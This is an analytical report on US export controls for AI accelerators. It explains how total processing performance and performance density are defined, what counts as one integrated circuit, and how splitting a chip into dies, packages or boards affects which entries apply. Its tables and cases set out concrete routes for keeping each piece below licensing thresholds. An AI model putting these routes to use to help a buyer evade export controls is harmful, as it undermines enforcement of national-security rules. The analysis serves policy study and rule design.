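# Splitting AI accelerators into smaller dies, packages or boards to stay under per-chip limits

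## Dies, packages, boards and the idea of a per-chip limit

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies that train and run advanced AI models buy these processors by the thousand. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful of them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, mainly uses a per-chip limit to decide which accelerators need a licence. Under this limit, the control applies to any chip whose performance reaches a set level.

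One way around such a limit is to divide the processor. Four pieces with a quarter of the performance each may all be sub-threshold, meaning below the level at which the control applies. If someone then joins them, the buyer has roughly the performance that regulators meant to withhold. How well this works depends on how much performance is lost in joining the pieces and on the counted unit, meaning the object to which the limit applies. The counted unit could be the piece of silicon, the finished chip, the circuit board, the computer or the whole data centre. Negotiators of an international treaty on AI computing power would also have to choose a counted unit.

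### From the die to the data centre

A chip factory, or foundry, prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The wafer is then cut into separate pieces called dies. An accelerator's main die carries the units that do the arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, the accelerator most often used as a yardstick in this field, that die measures 814 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp.

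A bare die is of little use to a customer until the foundry, or a contractor known as an OSAT ("outsourced assembly and test") company, bonds it into a package, the sealed unit that goes onto a circuit board. An accelerator's package normally also holds several stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory. These sit beside the processor because its arithmetic units are idle when data reaches them too slowly. A package may contain one processor die or several, and engineers call a die that works with others in the same package a chiplet. In everyday speech "chip" means the package, but people in the industry also use the word for the die, and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble with per-chip limits.

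One or more packages go onto a printed circuit board, which export law often calls an electronic assembly. Boards go into a server, or node, which is one computer. A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators. A data centre links thousands of servers through a network.

The links that carry data between parts at every level are called interconnect. Wires inside a die are the shortest, and they move the most data for the least energy. Each step outward, to the package, the board, the server and the network, usually brings less bandwidth and longer delays. Designers therefore prefer to keep as much as possible on one die or in one package, since splitting a processor makes communication between its parts slower and uses more energy.

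### Why governments chose the chip

The US controls are meant to prevent certain uses of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), named nuclear weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance in China among its concerns. A rule could in principle block only sales for such uses. BIS already had rules of that type, which applied when a person knew of the forbidden use, but it argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion had weakened them. Under that policy the state works to remove barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which goods will serve which. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS repeated the point, added that exporters had the same difficulty as the government, and described controls on specific technologies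 as its response.

A performance limit avoids much of this difficulty. The exporter can classify a chip from its datasheet before sale, without knowing what the buyer intends, and the classification is the same for every buyer. Outsiders can also check the classification. Under the licensing policy that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, an independent US laboratory must confirm the technical specifications of certain chips bound for China before export, and may do so by testing a sample from each batch.

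A per-chip limit is attractive because it makes finished products easy to classify, but it is much harder to apply to dies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its analysis of the 2023 rule that foundries lack the technology to work out a chip's performance from the design files they receive, and rely mostly on what the customer tells them.

The US control list restricts AI hardware mainly through two entries. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that both depend on the performance of "a single chip", whereas an older entry for computers adds up performance across several. BIS also refused a commenter's request to exempt computers that contain only one 3A090 chip, because exporters could then avoid the control by building the chip into something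 larger.

A single chip over the limit brings the whole server under 4A090, but a server does not come under 4A090 merely because it contains many chips that are each below the limit. Whether a server is covered therefore depends largely on what the law treats as one "integrated circuit", a term that covers more than a layman would expect.

### Total processing performance

The US measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the text of 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

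TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and it is the basic step in multiplying tables of numbers. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The operations per second on a datasheet usually include this factor already, so doubling them again would overstate the result.

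The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying the rate by the bit length puts the two on the same scale. In an example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest counts.

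For the H100, Nvidia's figure for the most powerful server version is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. So:

TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The 8-bit figure is about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same 15,800. Nvidia also advertises numbers twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some zeros, but the US definition counts only dense calculations.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of 3A090, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Some chips are controlled from 1,600 upwards, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. Below 1,600, neither test applies. BIS set these levels in October 2023. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes BIS made in November 2026 and does not include a change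 to these levels. A controlled chip can still be exported, but the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for an exception, and BIS will probably refuse licences for some destinations.

TPP measures only peak arithmetic, so two chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in useful speed if one has faster memory or better links to neighbouring chips. A processor split into pieces can therefore keep all of its TPP while losing some of its useful speed.

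### Why splitting works at all

TPP is a sum over processing units, so half of a chip's units have half of its TPP. If the H100's design were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the 4,800 limit. With ten parts, each would have about 1,580, which is also under 1,600. In general, if a design with total TPP T is split into more than T/L equal pieces, each piece falls below a limit L. These figures are idealised because real dies would lose some area to the links between them, but that raises the number of pieces only a little.

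Designers can respond to a lower per-chip limit by splitting an accelerator into smaller pieces, and the lower limit soon affects chips it was not meant to cover. CSET described how the problem probably looked to officials in 2023, who had reason to worry that Chinese companies would train large models on larger numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for all chips would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore combined the lower threshold with the density test and a test of whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

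Splitting an accelerator into smaller pieces matters because AI work divides well among separate processors. When a computer multiplies two tables of numbers, each block of the result depends on only some rows of one table and some columns of the other, so separate processors can compute separate blocks at the same time. Developers can also train several copies of a model on different examples and average the resulting corrections. They already use both methods across thousands of H100s, because no single accelerator could train a leading model in a reasonable time. A buyer of smaller pieces would use the same methods with more pieces.

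Processors that split a job have to exchange partial results, and they do no arithmetic while they wait for them. The wait grows with more pieces and slower links. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added the density test in 2023, it said the aim was to stop buyers from acquiring a larger number of smaller chips that, "if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips". The smaller chips can match the restricted chips in total TPP, but they train a model at most as fast, and how much slower they are depends on the level at which the buyer joins them.

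### Three routes from small pieces to a large processor

Take the H100-class design cut into four dies of about 3,960 TPP each, and a limit of 4,800.

The designer can put all four dies in one package. The links between them are short and fast, so the package behaves much like the undivided chip. This avoids a limit only if the limit applies to each die. According to CSET, US rules have required exporters since the first rule in October 2022 to calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board. The package in the example would therefore have a TPP of 15,800.

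A chipmaker could also ship the dies bare and have a company in another country package them. Each die would then cross the border separately, with a small TPP, before the large processor exists. CSET points out that a chip's TPP can change between the foundry and the packaging plant. It rises when several dies are packaged together, and it can fall for a single die because makers often switch off part of a chip during testing and packaging. Regulators applying a rule to bare dies therefore have to predict the TPP of the finished product.

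The designer can also make four small packages, each with its own memory, and leave the buyer to join them on boards or in servers. Each exported package is then a finished product that may be lawful to sell by itself. If the seller mounts the packages on one board before export, the US method of counting adds them up. If the buyer mounts them, or links them only through a server or a network, the single-chip test can only measure each package separately at the time of sale. In exchange, the buyer has to accept slower links between the packages.

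The evidence that companies do any of this is uneven. Their practice of designing chips to sit just under a limit is well documented. According to the law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), the 2022 rule applied only to chips that could move 600 gigabytes per second or more in and out, and CSET reports that Nvidia legally built its China-specific products around that number. Those products, however, were undivided chips with slower links. It is also well documented that restricted companies have obtained dies through intermediaries. The most prominent example is Huawei, which obtained dies made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The deception there was about who the customer was, not the size of the die.

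By contrast, there is no clear public case of a company splitting an accelerator expressly to stay under a performance limit, so this remains mostly a design possibility. Many makers use chiplets, but they have ordinary commercial reasons to, such as the better yield of small dies. The lack of a case is weak evidence that splitting would fail, because US rules have counted dies in one package together from the start. Putting the dies in one package is the most efficient way to rejoin them, but it has never given an exporter a legal advantage.

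### The US rules in order

- October 2022: BIS created 3A090 and 4A090, with a limit that combined chip performance and link speed.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed test, defined TPP, and added performance density.
- January 2025: BIS told foundries and OSAT companies to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise.
- January 2026: BIS moved chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth to case-by-case review for China and Macau.
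- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended licensing to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, with a threshold of 12 million TPP.

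## What US export law counts as one chip

To calculate a chip's TPP, an exporter adds up the performance of every processing unit "on the integrated circuit". Two exporters with identical goods can therefore reach different totals if they disagree about where one integrated circuit ends. If it ends at the edge of the die, a designer can stay under the limit by dividing an accelerator into four dies in one package. If it ends at the edge of the package, the dies must be in separate packages to stay under it. If a whole circuit board can be one integrated circuit, those packages must also be exported on separate boards.

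CSET holds that exporters must count everything on a circuit board together. BIS has not said this in 3A090 or its definitions, and on a close reading the case for counting together only what is in one package looks stronger.

### The wording of 3A090

The main limits in 3A090 apply to "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units". The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 does not define a processing unit, but a circuit's total processing performance is the same whether a designer describes the silicon as one large unit or as a hundred small ones. The total can change only if the boundary of the circuit is drawn differently.

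Several other passages in the entry make sense only if one integrated circuit can contain more than one die. The formula for performance density uses the area of all the "logic dies". A note for foundries and OSAT companies refers to the number of transistors in the "final packaged IC", which they find by adding up the counts for the dies inside. The paragraph on high-bandwidth memory excludes a "co-packaged integrated circuit" that contains both memory and a logic integrated circuit and mainly does processing. There, BIS uses "integrated circuit" for both the whole package and the logic circuit inside it. A single die can evidently be an integrated circuit, and so can a package of several dies, but none of these passages applies the term to anything larger than a package.

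The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has amended the entry since then, apparently without changing how an exporter adds up the TPP of one chip. In April 2026 it replaced dates in the note about foundries (BIS 2026). Its November 2026 rule amended both the control list and the part of the regulations that holds the definitions, but none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists alters the TPP calculation.

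### How the regulations define integrated circuits and boards

The definitions for the Export Administration Regulations, the body of rules that BIS enforces, are in BIS's *Part 772*. As of August 2026 it had no definition of "integrated circuit" alone. On the control list BIS puts defined terms in quotation marks, and in 3A090 it leaves "integrated circuits" without them. A note instead refers exporters to examples under an older electronics entry, 3A001.a. Those examples include four types that Part 772 does define:

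- A monolithic integrated circuit is a circuit formed in or on a single piece of semiconducting material, which in practice means a die.
- A multichip integrated circuit is two or more monolithic circuits "bonded to a common 'substrate'".
- A hybrid integrated circuit is a combination of integrated circuits, or of an integrated circuit with other electronic parts, that meets four conditions. At least one device in it has no housing of its own, the maker has connected the parts by typical chip-production methods, a user can replace it as a unit, and people cannot normally take it apart.
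- A three-dimensional integrated circuit is a collection of dies or active layers with vertical connections that pass right through a die, a layer, a substrate or an interposer. An interposer is a thin piece of material, often silicon, that carries the wiring between dies in a package.

Under the same definitions, a substrate is "a sheet of base material with or without an interconnection pattern". Integrated circuits and discrete components can sit on it or within it. Discrete components are separately packaged elements, such as resistors, that have their own external connections.

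The term for a board is "electronic assembly", from the computer category of the control list. It means a number of electronic components, possibly including integrated circuits, connected to perform a function. The assembly must be "replaceable as an entity and normally capable of being disassembled". A hybrid circuit is also replaceable as an entity but cannot normally be disassembled, and BIS uses that difference to separate circuits from boards, at least for these two terms.

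Unfortunately the definition of a multichip circuit has no condition about taking things apart, and CSET's argument depends on that definition.

### The case for counting the whole board

According to CSET, a manufacturer cannot escape the limit by mounting several separately packaged chips on one board, and exporters have to calculate performance density for the whole board too. In a footnote, CSET bases this on its view that the regulations' definition of integrated circuits is broad enough to include "multiple semiconductor packages bonded to a common printed circuit board substrate".

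The definition of a substrate gives this argument some support. A printed circuit board is a sheet of base material, usually fibreglass, with a pattern of copper connections, which matches the definition almost word for word. The definition also mentions discrete components, and manufacturers commonly mount separately packaged resistors and capacitors on ordinary boards. If the board is a substrate and soldering a package to it counts as bonding, then everything on the board is one multichip integrated circuit, and its TPP is the sum of the packages' TPPs.

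There are four difficulties with this:

- A multichip circuit consists of monolithic circuits, meaning dies, on a common substrate. On a circuit board the solder holds packages, while the dies are attached to the packages' own substrates. One could reply that the dies are attached to the board by way of their packages, but engineers normally use "bonded" for the direct attachment of a die.
- A modern accelerator package usually contains several dies already, so it is a multichip circuit itself. The definition does not provide for multichip circuits made out of other multichip circuits.
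- The definition of a hybrid circuit already covers combinations of integrated circuits, and BIS limited it with four conditions. A board of sealed packages fails the first, because every device on it has its own housing. If the same board qualified anyway as a multichip circuit, those conditions would exclude very little.
- The argument covers too much. An ordinary computer motherboard with several soldered chips would be a single integrated circuit, which is not how anyone in the industry uses the term. An exporter would have to add the main processor and the network chip to the total whenever they did arithmetic of the relevant kind.

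CSET cited a government briefing for its account of how to measure die area, but for boards it relied only on its own reading of the definitions. Officials may well have shared that reading in 2023, though the footnote does not cite them. CSET also warned that the list of chips it published with the analysis was not a compliance tool.

### Entry 4A090 and BIS's guidance

Entry 4A090 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and "components" that contain integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" in 3A090. That phrase, which appears in BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), means that at least one circuit inside the computer or board has to reach the limit by itself. The exporter checks the most powerful circuit and does not add the circuits' performance together.

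The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described entry 4A090 from the beginning as covering items that contain controlled circuits. Its 2022 summary refers to advanced computing circuits and computer commodities "that contain such ICs". Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (updated June 2026) likewise lists 4A090.a among the items "containing such '.a' ICs", meaning circuits that fall under 3A090.a.

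The structure of 4A090 also counts against treating a board as a circuit. BIS lists electronic assemblies there under their own defined name, as things that contain integrated circuits. If two packages soldered to a board already formed one integrated circuit, 3A090 would cover the board directly, and BIS would have much less reason to mention electronic assemblies in 4A090, though still some, for example to cover a large board with removable modules. An item can also fall under more than one entry. BIS (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries for goods that also meet the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. The overlap therefore doesn't contradict CSET's reading, but it makes that reading less natural.

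BIS's more detailed guidance also measures area by package. Asked in 2023 how to measure the area of a chip with mixed technologies, BIS said exporters should count the logic chiplets "within the package" that use non-planar transistors, the kind found in advanced dies. If a maker stacks logic dies, the exporter counts every level. BIS described a chiplet as a tiny integrated circuit designed to be combined with others "on an interposer in a single package". It did not mention other packages on the same board, though this was an obvious place to do so if it wanted exporters to include them.

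BIS also told licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item they wished to export, calculated by "adding the TPP for each integrated circuit". CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, carried this instruction in August 2026. An item could evidently contain several circuits, each with its own TPP. This is only modest evidence, because a server with several boards would contain several circuits even on CSET's view. The November 2026 rule also amended the part of the regulations that contained the instruction. Still, the instruction fits BIS's explanation in 2023 that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on "a single chip".

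The texts leave little doubt that exporters must add up all the processor dies in one package. For separate packages on one board, the better reading seems to be that each package has its own TPP. CSET's reading is still defensible, mainly because "substrate" is defined broadly, and none of the guidance above covers two packages on one board that are each below the threshold.

The point has mattered little in practice so far because a leading accelerator exceeds the limit with a single package. It would become important if designers began deliberately splitting accelerators. A company could then ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification of its product. Large exporters would probably take the cautious view in the meantime. One commenter told BIS that companies unsure about the 2022 rule would "over-comply", and CSET noted that firms often do far more than the regulations require.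 The uncertainty is therefore likely to restrain established companies more than a small seller willing to test the rule.

Congress could write the same uncertainty into law. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips, had versions in both houses in May 2025. As introduced, it covered products classified under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries. A law written this way would not define what counts as one chip, so its scope would depend on what BIS accepts as one integrated circuit.

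### Five cases

The two readings can be compared using a data-centre die that is as dense as the quarter of an H100 but has a TPP of 1,500, below every TPP limit in 3A090. The quarter itself, with a TPP of about 3,960, is unsuitable because a dense data-centre chip can fall under 3A090 from a TPP of 1,600 upwards, so each quarter would need a licence by itself. Each die has its own package except in the first and last cases. "Package reading" means the count stops at the package, and "board reading" means CSET's view.

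| Goods exported | Combined TPP | Package reading | Board reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies on one interposer, in one package | 6,000 | Covered | Covered |
| Two packages soldered to one board | 3,000 | Not covered | Covered |
| Eight boards with one package each, in one server | 12,000 | Not covered | Not covered, unless a shared board joins them |
| The same eight boards, shipped separately | 12,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
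| Four bare dies | 6,000 | Each die counts alone, but a foundry must presume that it is covered | The same |

The four dies on an interposer are easy to classify. They are monolithic circuits on a common substrate, so together they form a multichip circuit. If the interposer has vertical connections running through it, they probably also meet the definition of a three-dimensional circuit. Under either definition, their combined TPP is 6,000, above the 4,800 limit.

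The readings clearly give different results only for the two soldered packages. On the package reading, the board is an electronic assembly with two circuits of 1,500 each, and neither meets a limit. On the board reading, it is one circuit of 3,000, which is enough for a dense data-centre chip to need a licence.

On the package reading, putting eight boards in a server changes nothing. The server contains eight circuits with a TPP of 1,500 each, and under the words "any of which", neither the exporter nor BIS can add them together. The same is true for any number of boards. A computer with 85 such packages on separate boards would have a total TPP of 127,500, slightly more than a server with eight H100s, but none of its circuits would reach the limit.

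The board reading is less certain for a common server design in which eight accelerator modules plug into one large baseboard. CSET's summary, "up to and including a circuit board", could mean that the baseboard is the highest level and that all eight modules count together. But CSET's reasoning suggests that they count separately, because connectors hold the modules in place without bonding them. A manufacturer can change the legal result under either test, by replacing solder with a connector if the test is bonding, or by running cables between eight separate boards if the test is sharing a board.

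When the seller ships the same boards separately, each counts as 1,500 under both readings, and the buyer can install them in a server after delivery. BIS controls exports, re-exports and transfers, and a buyer who combines parts it already has is not obviously doing any of these.

A bare die is also an integrated circuit, because it is a monolithic circuit. The TPPs of separate dies are added together only once someone bonds the dies to a common substrate. BIS addresses this gap with the presumption it introduced for foundries and OSAT companies in January 2025.

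### Acts intended to evade

Some rules might apply to split goods regardless of which unit the law counts. The broadest is section 764.2(h) of the Export Administration Regulations, which forbids any transaction or other action intended to evade the regulations. It has no performance threshold, so it can apply to an export of small parts that would otherwise need no licence.

Proving intent and distinguishing evasion from lawful design are both difficult. Suppose a company has an order for a board that needs a licence. If it removes the packages and sends them to the same customer in several shipments, with instructions for putting them back, an investigator would have good evidence that the company divided the goods to avoid the licence. But if a company lists a small accelerator board in its catalogue, sells it to many customers and provides connectors for using several together, the connectors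 are weak evidence of evasion because ordinary customers also want to connect accelerators.

BIS's response to Nvidia's first chips for China suggests it does not regard designing below a limit as evasion in itself. According to CSET, BIS believed such chips could be almost as capable for training AI models, and it responded by rewriting the limits. A seller who split an accelerator would be in a weaker position if company records showed that the parts were meant only for reassembly by a restricted buyer. Without such records, officials would more likely respond by changing the rule again.

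Other prohibitions depend on knowledge instead of intent. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and an investigator may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions. This broad definition matters when there is an underlying violation to know about, such as a delivery to a forbidden end use. If every part is lawful to sell to that buyer for that use, knowing that the buyer will join them is not in itself a violation.

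### Goods shipped in pieces

Customs authorities normally classify an article shipped in pieces as the finished article, under a general rule of the Harmonized System, the international classification used for tariffs. One might expect export controls likewise to treat a kit of parts for a controlled board as the board.

The definitions quoted above do not cover an unassembled set of dies or components, because a multichip circuit consists of dies already bonded to a substrate and an electronic assembly consists of components already connected. BIS might still argue that a complete kit in one crate amounts to the finished product, particularly if assembly takes only a few minutes. It could also cite the ban on evasion.

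Even if BIS won that point, the server with eight small boards would still be outside 4A090. No circuit in the assembled server reaches the limit, so treating a kit as an assembled server doesn't change the result. The point matters only where assembly produces one larger integrated circuit, either from dies that belong in one package or, on CSET's reading, from packages that belong on one board.

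Part 772 has one definition that counts separate chips as one. BIS defines a "microprocessor microcircuit", roughly a general-purpose processor chip, to include chip sets "designed to operate together" to provide the same function. That wording depends on how the chips were designed, so they can count together even if they aren't bonded to a common substrate. BIS did not use the term in 3A090. If it extended the same idea to accelerators, four packages designed to work as one processor could count together even in separate boxes. This would create a new difficulty for exporters, because almost every data-centre accelerator is designed to operate with others of its kind.

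### The data-centre condition

Below a TPP of 4,800, 3A090 covers only chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". At 4,800 and above, it also covers other chips, but under lighter requirements.

According to CSET, officials and lawyers judge a chip's design partly by features such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and its marketing by press releases and datasheets. The design criterion helps against splitting because small accelerators need fast links to work together efficiently, and those links are evidence that the maker designed them for data centres. A chip without the links looks more like a consumer product, but is less useful to a buyer who wants to combine several in place of a large processor.

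However, the condition only narrows the control. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,500 is outside 3A090 even if the maker openly advertises it for training AI models. Between 1,600 and 4,800, the condition gives sellers another way to avoid the control, since chips that are truly designed and marketed for gaming need no licence under 3A090 even if the buyer intends to put thousands of them in a data centre.

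Whether the rule counts packages or boards also matters for gaming chips. Two gaming chips with a TPP of 3,000 each are outside 3A090 when packaged and sold separately. If they were mounted on one board, they would stay outside it if each package counts as a circuit, but if the whole board counts as one circuit, its TPP would be 6,000 and 3A090 would cover it regardless of its intended market.

Such a product might qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. As BIS explained in December 2023, an exporter sending eligible chips to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The exporter had to supply the TPP, the quantity, the parties and documents showing how the maker designed and marketed the product. BIS could demand a full licence application because of the quantity or the end user, even if the chip met all the technical conditions. Reviewing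 the quantity is a good way to detect splitting, since a buyer of smaller chips needs more of them. But the notification requirement applies only to products already covered by a control-list entry, so it doesn't apply to two packages of 1,500 TPP each on separate boards.

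## Tests on link speed, density and memory bandwidth, and how each responds to splitting

Once an exporter knows what counts as one chip, the effect of splitting it depends on which property BIS measures. Since 2022 BIS has set per-chip limits on four properties: TPP, the speed of the chip's links to other chips, performance density and memory bandwidth. Each piece of a split chip has only a share of the TPP and memory bandwidth, but the same performance density as the whole chip. Splitting also increases the need for link speed.

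### The link-speed test of 2022

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could move at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out, counting both directions (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The A100, Nvidia's leading accelerator before the H100, barely met both conditions. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 was well above both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and links of 900 gigabytes per second.

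The link condition makes most sense as a limit on how well a buyer could join powerful chips into large clusters. In such clusters, BIS officials could expect a powerful chip with slow links to be less useful for training than its TPP suggested.

But the control covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links. It sold the A800 and H800 in China with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and according to Del Sozzo and colleagues the silicon was otherwise basically identical to that of the A100 and H100. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. It kept the H100's full TPP, more than three times the limit.

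A company could instead have split a processor and given each piece the fastest links that would fit. The 2022 test did not limit links on chips with a TPP below 4,800, and a quarter of an H100 in its own package has a TPP of about 3,960. The test therefore restricted links only on large chips, although buyers of small chips depend on links more.

BIS dropped the condition in October 2023, after learning that some chips outside the control could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. Worldcrunch, a news site, likewise reported that the A800's lower bandwidth made no significant difference in some uses, and that many Americans saw the chip as a loophole. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for training. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Washington think-tank CNAS, said in its *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse* that the government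 might prefer to limit computing power alone because it would no longer have to look for the right combination of computing power and bandwidth. The drawback was again that this would probably affect chips for video games, a market worth $40 billion a year.

Link speed was also hard to measure consistently. One commenter asked BIS to define the transfer rate and explain how exporters should add it up over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter", but the limits it adopted in the same document don't include it. Since then, chips that pass the other tests have been allowed to have links of any speed. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, has the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second.

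If BIS had kept a link limit and applied it to every accelerator regardless of TPP, splitting would have been a poor response. In one common way of sharing a calculation, every chip produces a partial result of the same size, and the chips then add these results together. With the usual procedure, each of n chips does 1/n of the arithmetic but sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the result. That multiple is 1 for two chips and 1.8 for ten, and it never exceeds 2. When ten chips replace two, each does a fifth of the arithmetic but sends nearly twice as much data, so at a fixed link speed it spends far more of its time waiting.

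Many ordinary chips also need fast links. The processor in a network switch mostly moves data, and BIS told a commenter in 2023 that it had not intended its controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. A link-speed limit without a TPP condition would therefore need another way to distinguish accelerators from network chips. Buyers can also work around slow links by rearranging the calculation so that the chips exchange less data, as users of the H800 did.

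### Performance density and the ten-piece H100

BIS replaced the link condition with two tiers of limits, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which combine TPP with density. CSET distinguishes three results for an exporter: an ordinary licence requirement, eligibility for the Notified Advanced Computing exception, and no control. For a data-centre chip, the results are as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Result under the 2023 limits |
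|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a: licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a: licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b: licence or exception |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b: licence or exception |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| Under 1,600 | Any | Outside 3A090 |

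BIS described the chips in 3A090.b as less powerful ones that a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. It may have chosen the 5.92 limit with the A100 in mind. That chip has a total processing performance of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.0, just above the limit.

Density is useful against splitting for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a die has TPP T and area A, so that its density is T/A. If a designer cuts it into n equal pieces, each piece has TPP T/n and area A/n, and the density of each is:

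(T/n) / (A/n) = T/A.

Splitting a chip into n equal pieces divides both its total processing performance and its die area by n, so each piece has the same performance density as the original. The H100 has a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 15,800 / 814 = 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92.

| Equal pieces | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Density | Under a bare 4,800 limit? | Outside 3A090? |
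|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | No | No |
| 3 | 5,270 | 271 | 19.4 | No | No |
| 4 | 3,960 | 204 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 1,760 | 90 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 1,580 | 81 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

If BIS had only the TPP limit of 4,800, four pieces would be enough. The density test raises the number to ten, because a dense piece remains controlled until its TPP falls below 1,600.

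For dense chips, the density test therefore has the same effect as lowering the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600. This makes splitting harder but doesn't prevent it, since the ten pieces together still have the H100's TPP and use the same 814 square millimetres of silicon. Real pieces would be somewhat less dense than the whole chip, because each needs its own link circuits and memory connections, which take up area and add no TPP. They would still be over the density limit, since getting from 19.4 to below 5.92 would mean making every piece 3.3 times as large with the same TPP.

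More powerful chips have to be divided into more pieces to stay under the limits. Figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply a TPP of about 56,000 for Nvidia's B300, a later accelerator with two large dies in one package. A maker would have to divide it into 12 parts to get under 4,800 and about 35 to get under 1,600. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles about every 1.4 years. If BIS leaves the limits unchanged, the number of pieces needed to replace a leading chip will probably double at a similar rate, and joining them will become correspondingly harder.

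BIS could close the gap by removing the floor of 1,600, so that the density limit applied to chips of any size. Splitting a chip would then no longer avoid the limit. However, the control would also cover any small accelerator with a high enough performance density, possibly including chips for cameras and cars. The existing floor is already a compromise between closing the gap and sparing such chips, and lowering it would mean more licence applications for products that few officials worry about.

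BIS does use a density limit without a floor for memory. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. A maker can't escape it by selling smaller stacks, since a smaller stack with proportionally less bandwidth has the same ratio. BIS can omit the floor because high-bandwidth memory is a specialised product that buyers mostly want for accelerators and similar processors. The paragraph does not apply to memory that is already in a package with a processor. A tenth of an H100 packaged with a memory stack would therefore be outside 3A090.c, and its low TPP would keep it outside the other two paragraphs.

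*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how export controls assume that someone can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. The density test, for example, makes the pieces smaller and more numerous, but once they are small enough, BIS no longer controls how many a buyer connects.

### Which silicon counts as area

Counting more die area lowers a chip's calculated performance density, so an exporter near the limit wants a broad definition of area. BIS counts only the total area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, which it calls the applicable die area. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current is a raised fin or a stack of thin sheets instead of a flat region of the silicon, which lets engineers make the transistor smaller. Foundries have used non-planar transistors for advanced logic since roughly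 the 16-nanometre generation.

The answers that BIS published in December 2023 settle several details, partly in the exporter's favour:

- Exporters count the whole logic die, including the fast memory on it that serves as a cache. They do not have to subtract the parts that do no arithmetic.
- Every level of stacked logic counts, so a stack of two 400-square-millimetre dies has an applicable area of 800.
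- Exporters leave out high-bandwidth memory completely, because BIS regards it as memory and not logic.
- They also leave out planar chiplets. BIS knew of no single logic die that mixed the two types of transistor.

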